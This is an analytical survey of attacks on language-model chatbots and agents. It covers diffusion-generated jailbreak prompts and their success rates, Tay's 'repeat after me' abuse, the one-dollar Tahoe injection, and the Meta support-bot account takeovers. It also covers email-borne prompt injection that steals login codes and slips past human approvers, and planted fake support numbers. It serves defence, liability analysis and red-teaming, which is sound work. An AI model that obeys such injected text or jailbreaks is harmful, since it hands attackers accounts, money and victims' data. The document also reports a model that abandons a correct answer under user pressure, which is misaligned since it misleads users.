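Lüdke and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, did not need to train a model. They used a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, instead of writing from left to right. Because it has learned to restore missing tokens anywhere in a text, it can fill in a prompt from the response as well as a response from the prompt.

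The attack, called inpainting, puts 64 blanks in front of a fixed target response, and the diffusion model fills them in over 64 steps. At every step, the software restores the target response in case the model has changed it. The result is a prompt sampled from the diffusion model's distribution of prompts for that response. The attacker then sends prompts generated this way to a different model, the one under attack.

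The attack can succeed even if each prompt rarely works. If one prompt in a thousand works, a batch of 100 has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one that works, and a batch of 2,000 has an 86.5% chance.

Lüdke and colleagues generated 2,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful goals. They counted a goal as achieved if an automatic judge scored any reply above 0.5 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. This test is much looser than requiring the exact target response, which served only to guide the diffusion model. The last three columns of the table are for versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist attacks.

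| Attack | Phi 4 Mini | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3, latent adversarial training | Llama 3, circuit breakers | Llama 3, MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 97% | 96% | 70% | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| PGD (smooth search) | 40% | 68% | 13% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoDAN (evolves prompts) | 12% | 97% | 59% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR (a model revises failed prompts) | 33% | 57% | 25% | 14% | 7% | 1% |
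| Best-of-N (random changes to letters) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| Inpainting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 88% |

On the three ordinary models, Best-of-N did just as well by scrambling letters at random, also with 2,000 tries. Inpainting did better on the hardened models. Having many readable versions of a request doesn't fully explain this advantage, because 2,000 paraphrases per goal by a Llama model without safety training succeeded on 59%, 41% and 20% of goals for those models.

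The exact rates depend on the judge. With a different automatic judge, the rate on the MixAT model fell from 88% to 45%, compared with 1% for Best-of-N. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, found that automated judges can overstate success by up to 213% relative to human judgments. At that extreme, a true rate of 20% would appear as about 63%.

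The prompts also worked on GPT-5, a leading closed model of the time. With 100 prompts per goal and GPT-5 set to minimum reasoning, inpainting achieved 53% of the goals, compared with 13% for Best-of-N and 4% for GCG inputs prepared on Llama. If all goals were equally hard, 53% would mean that about one prompt in 130 worked. Filters that block improbable text would not help much, because the prompts had about the same perplexity as ordinary user messages.

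Writing one prompt takes 64 passes through the diffusion model, so writing all 2,000 takes 128,000. A GCG search for a single goal takes 256,000 runs of the model under attack, and the attacker has to repeat it for every new model. One set of diffusion prompts served all six models, and many goals need far fewer than 2,000 prompts. Lüdke and colleagues estimate that inpainting uses orders of magnitude less computation than its competitors. Their estimate leaves out the replies of the model under attack, which on a live service could mean 2,000 queries per goal, all visible to the operator.

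They also derive a guarantee. Let *q* be the distribution of text that all these models learn to imitate, and let *S* be the set of prompts that would succeed under *q* with a margin to spare. The margin allows for the difference between *q* and the model under attack. If the diffusion model's prompts differ from those under *q* by at most ε₁, the chance that at least one of *N* prompts works is no lower than

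$$1-\Big(1-\big(q(S\mid y^{*})-\varepsilon_1\big)\Big)^{N}$$

The bound is useful only if *q*(*S*|*y*\*) is larger than ε₁. Against a hardened model, perhaps one prompt in a thousand works, so the diffusion model would have to match *q* to within a thousandth, which is implausible for 64-token text. The measured success rates are therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

The theory correctly predicts that diffusion models trained on more text make better attackers. Against the MixAT model, the attack success rate rose from 5% to 80% to 88% as the training text grew from 0.58 to 2.3 to 20 trillion tokens, although the weakest attacker also had a different kind of initial training. Instruction-tuned diffusion models did poorly, apparently because that tuning teaches them only to generate responses from prompts. Lüdke and colleagues suggest that developers release only instruction-tuned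 versions. This would help with future models, but anyone can already download the untuned models used in the experiments.

### Finding the prompts first

Developers can run the same searches to find and fix weaknesses before release. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of leading models now use automated prompt search for this purpose. It also reports that a well-trained model refuses nearly every early prompt, so all the prompts score zero and the prompt writer has nothing to learn from. Developers have an advantage over outsiders because they can use their own model's token probabilities to see which refused prompts came closest to working.

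Models trained to write prompts can also find failures that fixed tests miss. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models stand by a correct answer when a user wrongly disputes it. On four of the five models tested, fixed tests published in early 2024 found failures in at most 1.4% of cases, while a small model trained against each target model found failures in 21% to 52%. In one conversation, Qwen3-8B correctly named the winner of the 2021 Australian Open men's singles, then apologised after two angry messages and named someone else. The forced sentence, "I made a mistake", is harmless in itself, but a user who is honestly mistaken could trigger the same failure.

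In a test of whether models remember a user's stated preferences, however, the fixed examples exposed more failures than the models trained to write prompts did on three of the five models tested. This doesn't fit the paper's summary, which says that fixed tests find few or no failures.

Huang and colleagues also had a form of the repetition problem. At first, their prompt writer sent the same message at every turn and the target model repeated its replies, so they added a penalty for overlap between turns. Each prompt writer still tended to produce a single pattern that worked, which is a serious limit for developers because fixing one pattern may leave others open. Training several writers on different examples produced different patterns.

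Developers can use such prompts as training data. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to write 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best for each, 1,600 in all. They then trained the model under test to make the harmful response less probable and a refusal more probable. He and Glass followed the same plan in 2019, but found the inputs by gradient search. Hu and colleagues report substantially higher robustness than with earlier methods, and Lüdke and colleagues confirm that this training makes inpainting much less successful.

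A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If 2,000 prompts from one writer all fail, a developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 670 of that writer's prompts would work, but this limit doesn't apply to prompts from a different writer. Someone who had tested the MixAT model only with Best-of-N would have found a weakness for 2 goals in 100, while inpainting found one for 88 with the same number of tries.

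## Public chatbots steered by hand: Tay, a car dealer's bot and the question of who is harmed

The investigator models of 2025 often made a target model output a chosen string by asking it to repeat the string. Twitter users had found the same trick by hand in March 2016, when Microsoft released its chatbot Tay. People have since steered several other public chatbots without a search algorithm.

### Tay

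Microsoft presented Tay as an experiment in conversation and gave it the manner of a teenage girl. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers trained it on anonymised public data and lines by professional comedians, and meant it to learn more language from the people it talked to. A few hours after launch, someone posted a link to Tay's account on the message board 4chan and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Within 16 hours Tay had tweeted more than 95,000 times, and so many of the tweets were abusive that Microsoft suspended the account.

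Many of the worst tweets came from a built-in function. A user who wrote "repeat after me" could make Tay tweet whatever came next, as The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported after a search through Tay's tweets. This is the easiest way to force a reply, since the target response can be almost any text and the trigger input is the same text with three words in front. But the function would be just as dangerous in a chatbot with hand-written rules, so these tweets are poor evidence for the weakness of neural networks that Liu and colleagues had in mind when they cited Tay.

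Tay produced some of its other statements without a user dictating them. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum attributes this language to what Tay had absorbed from the trolls. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, likewise describes the incident as an attack on Tay's training data, which users skewed towards racist language, partly through the repeat function.

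This is plausible because Tay was built to learn from users, but there is little public evidence for it. The sentence about Gervais could also have come from the data Tay learned from before its launch. Over 15 hours, Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also tweeted "i love feminism now", which looks more like recombined scraps of text than a view learned from users. Only Microsoft could have compared Tay's replies before and after the flood of messages.

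Microsoft's explanation changed within days. It first called some of Tay's replies inappropriate and "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it", then blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the head of its research division, apologised. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) notes that Lee attributed the vulnerability to a "critical oversight" but didn't specify what Microsoft had overlooked. Lee also wrote that the company had stress-tested Tay under various conditions. If so, either the tests missed the repeat function or nobody anticipated how strangers would use it.

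The Prindle Institute recounts that Tay briefly came back online by accident, tweeted offensive remarks about drugs, and went offline again. Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, shut down conversations about subjects such as politics and religion, and left the chat if the user persisted.

### A car for one dollar

In December 2023, Chris White, a software engineer in California, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer. He noticed that the chat window ran on ChatGPT and asked it to write a computer program, which it did. His screenshots spread, and other people came to see what they could make the chatbot do.

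One of them, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot to agree with everything the customer said and to end each reply by declaring it a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe SUV, and the chatbot accepted and added the closing phrase. This was a direct prompt injection in NIST's sense, and the closing phrase was Bakke's target response. His post drew more than 20 million views, according to Colombia One's *Dealership AI Chatbot Sells Car for $1* (2024).

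Another user, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot which deal to offer. The Decoder reported that he got it to cut the price of a used Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and add a weekend at a luxury resort. This deal amused fewer people, but without the resort it would be more awkward for a dealer than the previous one, because a real salesperson might take 7% off a used car.

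The viral screenshots don't show how often such attempts failed. Aharon Horwitz, whose company Fullpath supplied the chatbot, told reporters that there were far more failures than successes and that people had been "at it for hours". Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) confirmed from some of the logs that the chatbot often refused. Neither Horwitz nor the reporter gave a count. Even a high refusal rate is a weak defence, because someone who keeps trying needs only one successful screenshot.

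Horwitz's team shut down the chatbot on that dealer's site. He argued that ordinary shoppers ask about brake lights and service appointments, and that the chatbot had never revealed confidential data.

A month later, a similar incident embarrassed the delivery company DPD. The Guardian's *DPD AI chatbot swears, calls itself 'useless' and criticises delivery firm* (2024) reports that Ashley Beauchamp, a musician who could get no help with a missing parcel, began playing with the company's chatbot and got it to swear and write a poem about its own uselessness. DPD blamed an error after a system update and disabled the AI part of the chat.

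### What an automated search would add

These people had black-box access and used plain English. They didn't need gradients, a second model or 256,000 runs, and there is little reason to spend that much effort on a chatbot that follows direct instructions. Searching for adversarial inputs becomes useful when easy tricks stop working or when the attacker wants more than a joke.

Automation would first help an attacker reach many chatbots at once. Horwitz estimated that several hundred dealers used Fullpath's chatbots. A person has to manipulate each one through conversation, whereas a program can send the same input to all of them. An attacker can also tune that input in advance to work under many different system prompts, as Geiping and colleagues did on LLaMA-2. But they had the model's parameters, and the gibberish inputs this tuning produces seldom work on other companies' closed models.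 An attacker on a service like the dealer's would probably do better with readable prompts from a model trained to write them.

The clearest advantage of the refund attack on LLaMA-2 over steering by hand is reliability. It worked every time, whereas Bakke and the others tried for hours and posted what worked. This matters little to someone who wants a single funny picture, but a lot to someone who wants to repeat the result on demand or sell the input to others.

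An input can also look innocent. Anyone reading the dealer's logs can see what Bakke was doing, and strings of random tokens are even easier to spot. The readable prompts of Lüdke and colleagues would at least get past a filter for improbable text, but a person might still notice something odd, because a fluent prompt can have an obvious purpose. No experiment described so far has shown an input that forces a company's live chatbot to make a valuable promise and that the company's staff would take for a normal question.

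### Did these users fool only themselves?

Horwitz remarked that if you want any chatbot to do silly tricks, you can get it to. A sceptic could build on this and argue that forced replies harm nobody:

1. Only the person who typed the input sees the reply.
2. That person knows where the reply came from, so it can't deceive him.
3. If he shows it to others, he could have had the same effect with a forged screenshot.
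4. Forcing a reply therefore gives him no power over anyone that he did not have already.

The argument fits the one-dollar Tahoe quite well. Bakke read a sentence he had dictated, and the reporter for Business Insider judged that the deal was not legally binding. The dealer lost its chatbot for a time and got some bad publicity.

It does not fit Tay, which replied in public. Another user prompted Tay to insult Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom online mobs had already harassed for years. Quinn, who had no part in the input or the joke, came across the insult on Twitter. The user could have posted the same insult himself, but by using Tay he made it come from Microsoft's account and didn't have to put his own name to it.

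The point about forgery is stronger. The dealer's and DPD's chatbots replied in a private window, and strangers learned of the replies only from screenshots, which anyone can fake. Still, a company can check its logs for the exchange and can honestly deny it only if it is fake. DPD told reporters that the exchange came from its own chatbot, in a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*, and Fullpath's logs confirmed the story of the dealer's bot. A genuine screenshot also shows readers that the company has put an unreliable chatbot in front of its customers.

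Other people can also repeat a real attack. White's request for a computer program attracted the people who obtained the responses about the one-dollar car and the discounted Trax, and Fullpath had to switch the chatbot off. A forged picture might have attracted the same people, but if the chatbot had refused their requests, they would not have obtained those responses. For mocking a company, though, a good forgery may work nearly as well. The cost to companies is unclear, as none of the reports on the dealer or DPD gives a figure for lost sales.

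The sceptic's argument is weakest when somebody relies on the reply. A person who forces a reply knows how it was produced, but a customer who gets a false answer to an honest question does not, and neither does a company that a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud. Courts have begun to decide who is liable in such cases.

### An honest customer: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full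 price, applied within the 90 days and was turned down. An Air Canada employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims body in British Columbia. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Under that rule, a claimant must show five things:

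1. The company owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. It made a statement that was untrue or misleading.
3. It was negligent in making the statement.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on the statement.
5. The claimant lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that it makes no difference whether a false statement comes from a chatbot or a static page. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another.

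He awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Two sums in the decision are off by $10 each, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been $670.88.

Rivers found that Air Canada had carelessly misinformed a customer, who lost money by believing it. He did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, so people who cite the case as proof that a chatbot's promise binds the company, as they often do, go further than the decision. Rivers also did not learn what kind of chatbot it was, because the airline gave no information about it. It may have been an old-fashioned scripted one. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other lawyers, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather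 superficial analysis. That is fair, but courts with more authority have since reached similar conclusions.

### Rulings in 2026

The closest case is a German one about Aesthetify, a cosmetic medical practice run by two doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 the practice's chatbot wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm gave its judgment on 12 May 2026. The association has published the judgment.

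Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that another company had built it, and that all the texts it drew on were correct. The court nevertheless treated the answers as the practice's own commercial conduct, because the practice had set the chatbot running and had enough control over it. After the complaint, Aesthetify had a new instruction added to the chatbot's prompt, along with a filter for the German word for "specialist", and the false answers stopped. The court took this as evidence of control. It added that this question was an obvious one for patients to ask, so a careful operator would have dealt with it before launch.

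Aesthetify also argued that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The judges replied that many consumers trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people, and that a company that expected customers to distrust its chatbot would be unlikely to install one. They ordered Aesthetify to stop the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each future breach. The law on unfair competition did not require proof that anyone had lost money. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

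A chatbot can also harm someone who never used it. A 2016 commentary kept by the AI Incident Database expressed doubt that Quinn or Gervais would sue over Tay's tweets. Ten years later a German publishing house sued Google over the AI-written summaries shown above its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the summaries had wrongly linked the publisher to subscription scams, and that on 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable and granted an interim injunction. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the ruling and note that the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Security Management reports that Google has announced an appeal.

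The false summaries appeared for certain searches that included words such as "scam", according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. Google was still held liable, even though the user's wording had, in a loose sense, invited the answer. The publisher had not typed those words, and a cautious customer might well type them before paying for a subscription.

A Chinese court, by contrast, did not treat a chatbot's promise as binding. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked an AI assistant about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, the assistant insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, City News Service reports. In January 2026 the court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system has no legal standing to declare an intention and, according to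 Sixth Tone, added that the developer had not authorised the system to do so on its behalf. Neither side appealed. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the Chinese approach as fault-based.

The Hangzhou court's ruling conflicts less with *Moffatt* than it appears to. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to tell customers about matters such as fares, and Moffatt spent money relying on its answer. Liang used a general-purpose assistant that nobody had set up to settle claims, and he wanted the promised sum itself. The Hangzhou court's reasoning would be harder to apply to a promise from a shop's own sales bot, because the shop has at least authorised the bot to talk about prices.

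DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no decided US case like those of Air Canada and Aesthetify as of June 2026. A California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that their AI system caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that others, possibly including the claimant, were partly at fault.

### A promise extracted on purpose

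Moffatt, Liang and the consumers in the Aesthetify case had not manipulated anything. Rivers accepted Moffatt's claim because Moffatt had no reason to know that the chatbot was wrong. If Bakke had sued the dealer for his Tahoe on the same grounds, he could have shown that the chatbot's statement was false, and perhaps that the dealer had been careless. But he could not have shown that he had lost anything, or that he had reasonably relied on the statement, since he had told the chatbot to agree with whatever he said and so had every reason to know that it was wrong.

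Arguing that the chatbot had made a contract would not help him either. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024), an American law firm's analysis, compares a chatbot to a vending machine, a tool through which a company can make contracts. The company is bound only if customers reasonably understand that it has authorised the tool to make contracts. A customer who has just overridden the company's instructions can't claim to understand that. Fraser's discount looks more like a normal deal, but he got it by pretending to be a manager, so he also knew that the dealer had not approved it.

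The German judges wrote that they did not have to decide whether a different rule applies when a user provokes a false answer with slanted questions, because the questions about Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick were neutral.

No court has settled how to treat the wide range of behaviour between Moffatt and Bakke. For example, a customer might ask a chatbot for a discount again and again, without lying or giving it instructions. If the chatbot samples its replies and grants the discount 2% of the time, fifty requests give a 64% chance of at least one yes. Haggling is normal when people buy cars, so the customer has done nothing dishonest. But after dozens of refusals, he would struggle to claim he believed the one yes was the dealer's considered offer.

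Real disputes of this middling kind have started to appear. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* cites a February 2026 Reddit post in which a British shopkeeper asks what to do after a chatbot offered a customer 80% off an order of more than £8,000. The article argues that a business should stand behind whatever its chatbot says, because otherwise it has too little reason to invest in safeguards. This is persuasive when the customer was honest, but applying the rule to everyone would reward people for attacking chatbots, and the costs would fall on small shops that bought the software from someone else.

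Some companies honor a chatbot's mistaken offer without a ruling against them. In 2026 a customer who was only negotiating with BMW Toronto's chatbot was offered 27,162.79 Canadian dollars for his used car, because the chatbot used the amount he still owed as the price. The Drive reported that the dealership withdrew the offer, then reinstated it after a call from the broadcaster CBC.

If liability depends on what the customer could reasonably believe, the transcript becomes the operator's main evidence. Bakke's transcript would have immediately defeated any claim he brought. But an attacker who used an innocent-looking trigger input would leave a transcript with a normal question and a generous answer, and a judge would have little basis for distinguishing that attacker from Moffatt.

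## Support agents that act and answers planted by outsiders: the incidents of 2026

The car dealer's chatbot could agree to sell a Tahoe for one dollar, but staff would still have had to hand over the car. By 2026 some companies had given their support bots the power to reset passwords, change customer records and send email. Anyone who manipulates such a bot can make it take these actions, which may harm someone who never used the chatbot.

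### From chosen words to chosen actions

A language model only produces text, so it acts through the operator's software, which runs commands it finds in that text. The operator gives the model a list of functions, such as "send a reset code to this address", and a format for calling them. When the model writes a call in that format, the software runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and lets the model continue.

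This makes the attacker's task easier in one respect, because an attacker who wants an action doesn't care what the bot writes around the call. The probability of an action *a*, written *P*(*a*|*x*), is the total probability of all the outputs that contain a call for *a*. This total can be large even if each output is improbable, as with the many possible wordings of an insult.

The software can still block a call. Let *c* be the probability that it lets an improper call through, so that each attempt succeeds with probability *P*(*a*|*x*) × *c*. If the software checks that the customer owns the account, *c* is close to zero and clever wording barely helps an attacker. If it checks nothing, *c* is 1 and the model is the only barrier.

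Two thought experiments help to separate these causes. In the first, a plain web form with the same powers replaces the model. In the second, the replacement is an ideal model that nobody can talk into breaking its instructions. If the attack would still work in both cases, steering the model was not the main problem.

### Instagram accounts for the asking

In March 2026 Meta announced an AI support assistant to help Facebook and Instagram users "resolve account problems" (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*). On 31 May, word spread on Telegram of a way to use it to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the assistant would add a new email address to an existing account as part of a password reset. The attacker named the account and supplied an address, and the code meant for the owner went to that address.

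According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, the assistant apparently relied on the account holder's location as a check. Attackers got past this with a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

Over that weekend attackers briefly put pro-Iranian images on the dormant Obama White House account and on that of a senior US Space Force official. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) also names as victims the beauty retailer Sephora and Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta. Most of the victims were not famous. Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026) reports that sellers offered stolen account names on dark web markets. Meta confirmed that 20,225 accounts were "potentially compromised", so the number of completed takeovers may be lower.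 Some headlines, such as Fadilpašić's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026), describe all of these accounts as stolen.

The account owners had not written to the assistant or read anything it wrote, and some learned of the attack only when they could no longer log in. The sceptic's argument that people who force a chatbot to give a chosen reply fool only themselves therefore doesn't apply here.

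Reports disagree about how long this went on. Tech Times says email verification was missing for six weeks, while Tangermann cites Telegram messages, reviewed by the news site 404 Media, as evidence that the flaw was several months old. If six weeks is right, the average was about 480 accounts a day. People have long tricked human support staff into resetting passwords, but each attempt required a separate phone call.

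Meta issued an emergency patch, and its spokesman Andy Stone wrote on 1 June that the company was "securing impacted accounts". Meta then sent breach notices to the people affected. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that the flaw exposed accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Tangermann writes that attackers could complete two-factor authentication after changing the address, but the code they received probably only confirmed the new address.

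Meta blamed a failure of email verification during the password reset, according to Muncaster (2026) in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*. A web form that sent reset codes to any address a visitor typed would have exposed the same accounts. Even an ideal model would have exposed them, because a thief's request reads the same as one from an owner who has lost access to an old mailbox. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the trick hardly counted as prompt injection and blamed Meta for connecting its support system to a chatbot that could skip through the whole recovery process.

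The request that Willison quotes from a video of the attack is short and polite, and reads like an ordinary customer's message. It contains no attempt to talk the assistant out of confirming the old address. The verdict would change if Meta had instructed the assistant to confirm that address and attackers had persuaded it not to.

### Phishing from the company's own address

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, looked for similar flaws before criminals could use them and presented his results at the hacker conference DEF CON 34. The work earned more than $50,000 in "just a few weekends" from bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026, *Hacking AI customer service agents*).

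One of the flaws began with a feature that many chatbots have, with or without AI, which is an offer to email the customer a copy of the conversation. The copy includes whatever the customer typed, so a person who can direct it to someone else can send them text of their choosing in an email from the company. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that most security teams would treat this alone as a curiosity.

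One company's bot also accepted messages by email and identified customers by the displayed sender address, which a sender can fake. De Ceukelaire emailed it a simple instruction under the victim's address, and the bot sent the victim a phishing message from the company's real support address. People often check the sender to decide whether a message is genuine, and this message would have passed that check.

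The company did not verify the sender, so the attacker could choose who received the email. A web form with the same fault would also have sent it, but could only have passed on the attacker's own words. The attacker could tell the model to compose the message, so the false text appeared as the company's reply. An ideal model would have refused to write it, though the transcript feature could still have delivered text the attacker had typed. Fixing the sender check would have done more than fixing the model, because it would have stopped the attacker from writing in the victim's name.

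The same weakness is more dangerous when the bot can read billing statements, edit a profile or move money. In some cases De Ceukelaire could impersonate the victim and receive the bot's answer, which would expose private data.

Several of the other flaws have little to do with language models, and programmers made similar mistakes long before chatbots could write their own replies. Two parts of a system may interpret the same email address differently, so one approves the attacker and the other fetches the victim's record. A limit on guesses at a security code may reset when the attacker enters the same address in a slightly different form. A company may also secure its chat window well but leave its phone line poorly protected.

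Steering a support agent matters much more when the agent reads the company's inbox, which also receives login codes from other services, including codes for the company's social media accounts. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe how a short, innocent-looking email could contain instructions for handling the next message from such a service, causing the agent to pass a code to the attacker. This is prompt injection in the usual sense, and an ordinary mail program would never follow instructions written in an email. Even if the model follows them, the theft works only if the agent can both read login codes and send data outside the company.

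Some companies have an employee approve what the agent proposes, but Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also found ways around this. An email can contain one version for people and another for software, so the employee approves a normal request while the agent follows a different one. An attacker can also include a forged earlier exchange, and some support consoles display it as if a colleague had written it. In their example, a forged approval leads to a $4,200 refund.

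They conclude that human oversight alone does not make a system safer. Their examples support a narrower conclusion, that employees can't catch text that is missing from their screen or attributed to the wrong author. An employee who saw the same text as the agent, labeled with its true author, would have had a fair chance of stopping the refund.

Nobody is known to have lost money or data through these flaws. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not name the companies that ran the support bots, and they describe the attacks that worked without counting the bots that resisted. Their work is therefore good evidence that such attacks are possible, but it doesn't reliably show how common the flaws are. The bounties suggest that companies took at least some of the reports seriously, but the public account doesn't describe their repairs. In a related case, hidden text in an email led the AI assistant in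 Google's Chrome browser to leak a security code while drafting a reply. The Chrome programme marked the report "Won't Fix".

An attacker can also plant answers without contacting the bot. Some support bots answer from the company's help pages, which a program collects at intervals. If the program also collects the public comments on those pages, anyone can add to the material the bot answers from. De Ceukelaire posted a comment about a nonexistent discount code. When a customer asked about discounts, the bot could then cite the comment as if it were company policy.

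### False numbers on the open web

General-purpose chatbots take their facts from a much larger collection of pages, and scammers have been adding to it. In September 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* described research by Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, three veterans of Israeli military intelligence. They found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its search results, sometimes gave fake support numbers, email addresses and login pages for 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Bank of America. The researchers called the campaign Dark Sourcery.

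The attackers published tens of thousands of pages, many of them PDF files, on government and university sites and on sites that anyone can post to. They did not control the chatbots or the questions. They wrote the pages for people in a hurry, such as a traveller whose flight has been cancelled or a customer locked out of a bank account. Someone who calls the number reaches a convincing call centre, which overcharges for a real service or steals card details and passwords.

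In the terms of the laboratory studies, the planted page is part of the input and the scammer's number is the target response. An innocent person supplies the rest of the input. Write *d* for the planted text and *q* for a user's question, which the attacker cannot see in advance. The attacker wants to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\,P(d\text{ is fetched}\mid q)\;P(\text{the reply gives the number}\mid q,d)\,\big]$$

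Publishing thousands of pages raises the first probability. Writing them in a form that AI systems like to cite helps with both.

An attacker can profit even if the chatbot rarely repeats the planted number. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chatbot fetches a planted page for 2% of the relevant questions and repeats the page's false number half of those times. A tester who asks ten times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the number, but about 1,000 of 100,000 customers who each ask once will see it.

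This helps to explain why the researchers and the companies disagreed. The researchers stressed that their results were statistical and that an attack did not reappear every time they repeated a question. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), OpenAI closed their report because the results could not be reproduced reliably. Google replied that such misinformation fell outside its programme for reporting vulnerabilities. Requiring a flaw to be reproducible on demand suits sampled replies badly, because a false number that appears once in 100 answers still reaches customers. The requirement makes sense for ordinary software, where a fault usually recurs under the same conditions. Neither response was a fix, although either company may have removed pages or adjusted its search without announcing it.

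### What the campaign is known to have done

The figure of 374 counts brands whose customers the attackers targeted. The researchers' system flagged an attack when a chatbot gave a wrong contact detail and based it on a source that appeared to exist to spread false information. This shows that chatbots repeated planted details, but not how many customers saw them, called a planted number or lost money.

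The requirement of a suspicious source was sensible. Chatbots also give wrong addresses when nobody has attacked them, so counting every wrong answer as an attack would have greatly inflated the results. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked models of the GPT-4.1 family for the login pages of 50 brands. Help Net Security's *You can’t trust AI chatbots not to serve you phishing pages* reports that 34% of the domains they suggested did not belong to the brand. Most of those were unregistered or empty, so a criminal could have claimed them afterwards.

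At least one person has lost money in this way, though not necessarily to this campaign. ThreatCluster's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number* relays a 2025 Washington Post report about a property developer who wanted to reach the cruise company Royal Caribbean. He called the number in Google's AI Overview, gave his card details to a knowledgeable representative, and later found suspicious charges. His case can't be used to estimate the losses from pages found a year later.

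Other researchers had seen the method before. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape reported what it believed was the first real campaign of this type, which directed travellers to fake airline call centres. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes scammers who targeted people looking for a number to report fraud, including users of Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. Such people have already lost money and are desperate to reach someone.

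The planted pages contain false information, not instructions, so a model that ignored every instruction outside its system prompt would still repeat a false phone number. A plain search engine would list the same pages, and Gizmodo points out that con artists have used Google Search in this way for years. Most of the fault therefore lies in not checking the number against the company's official site.

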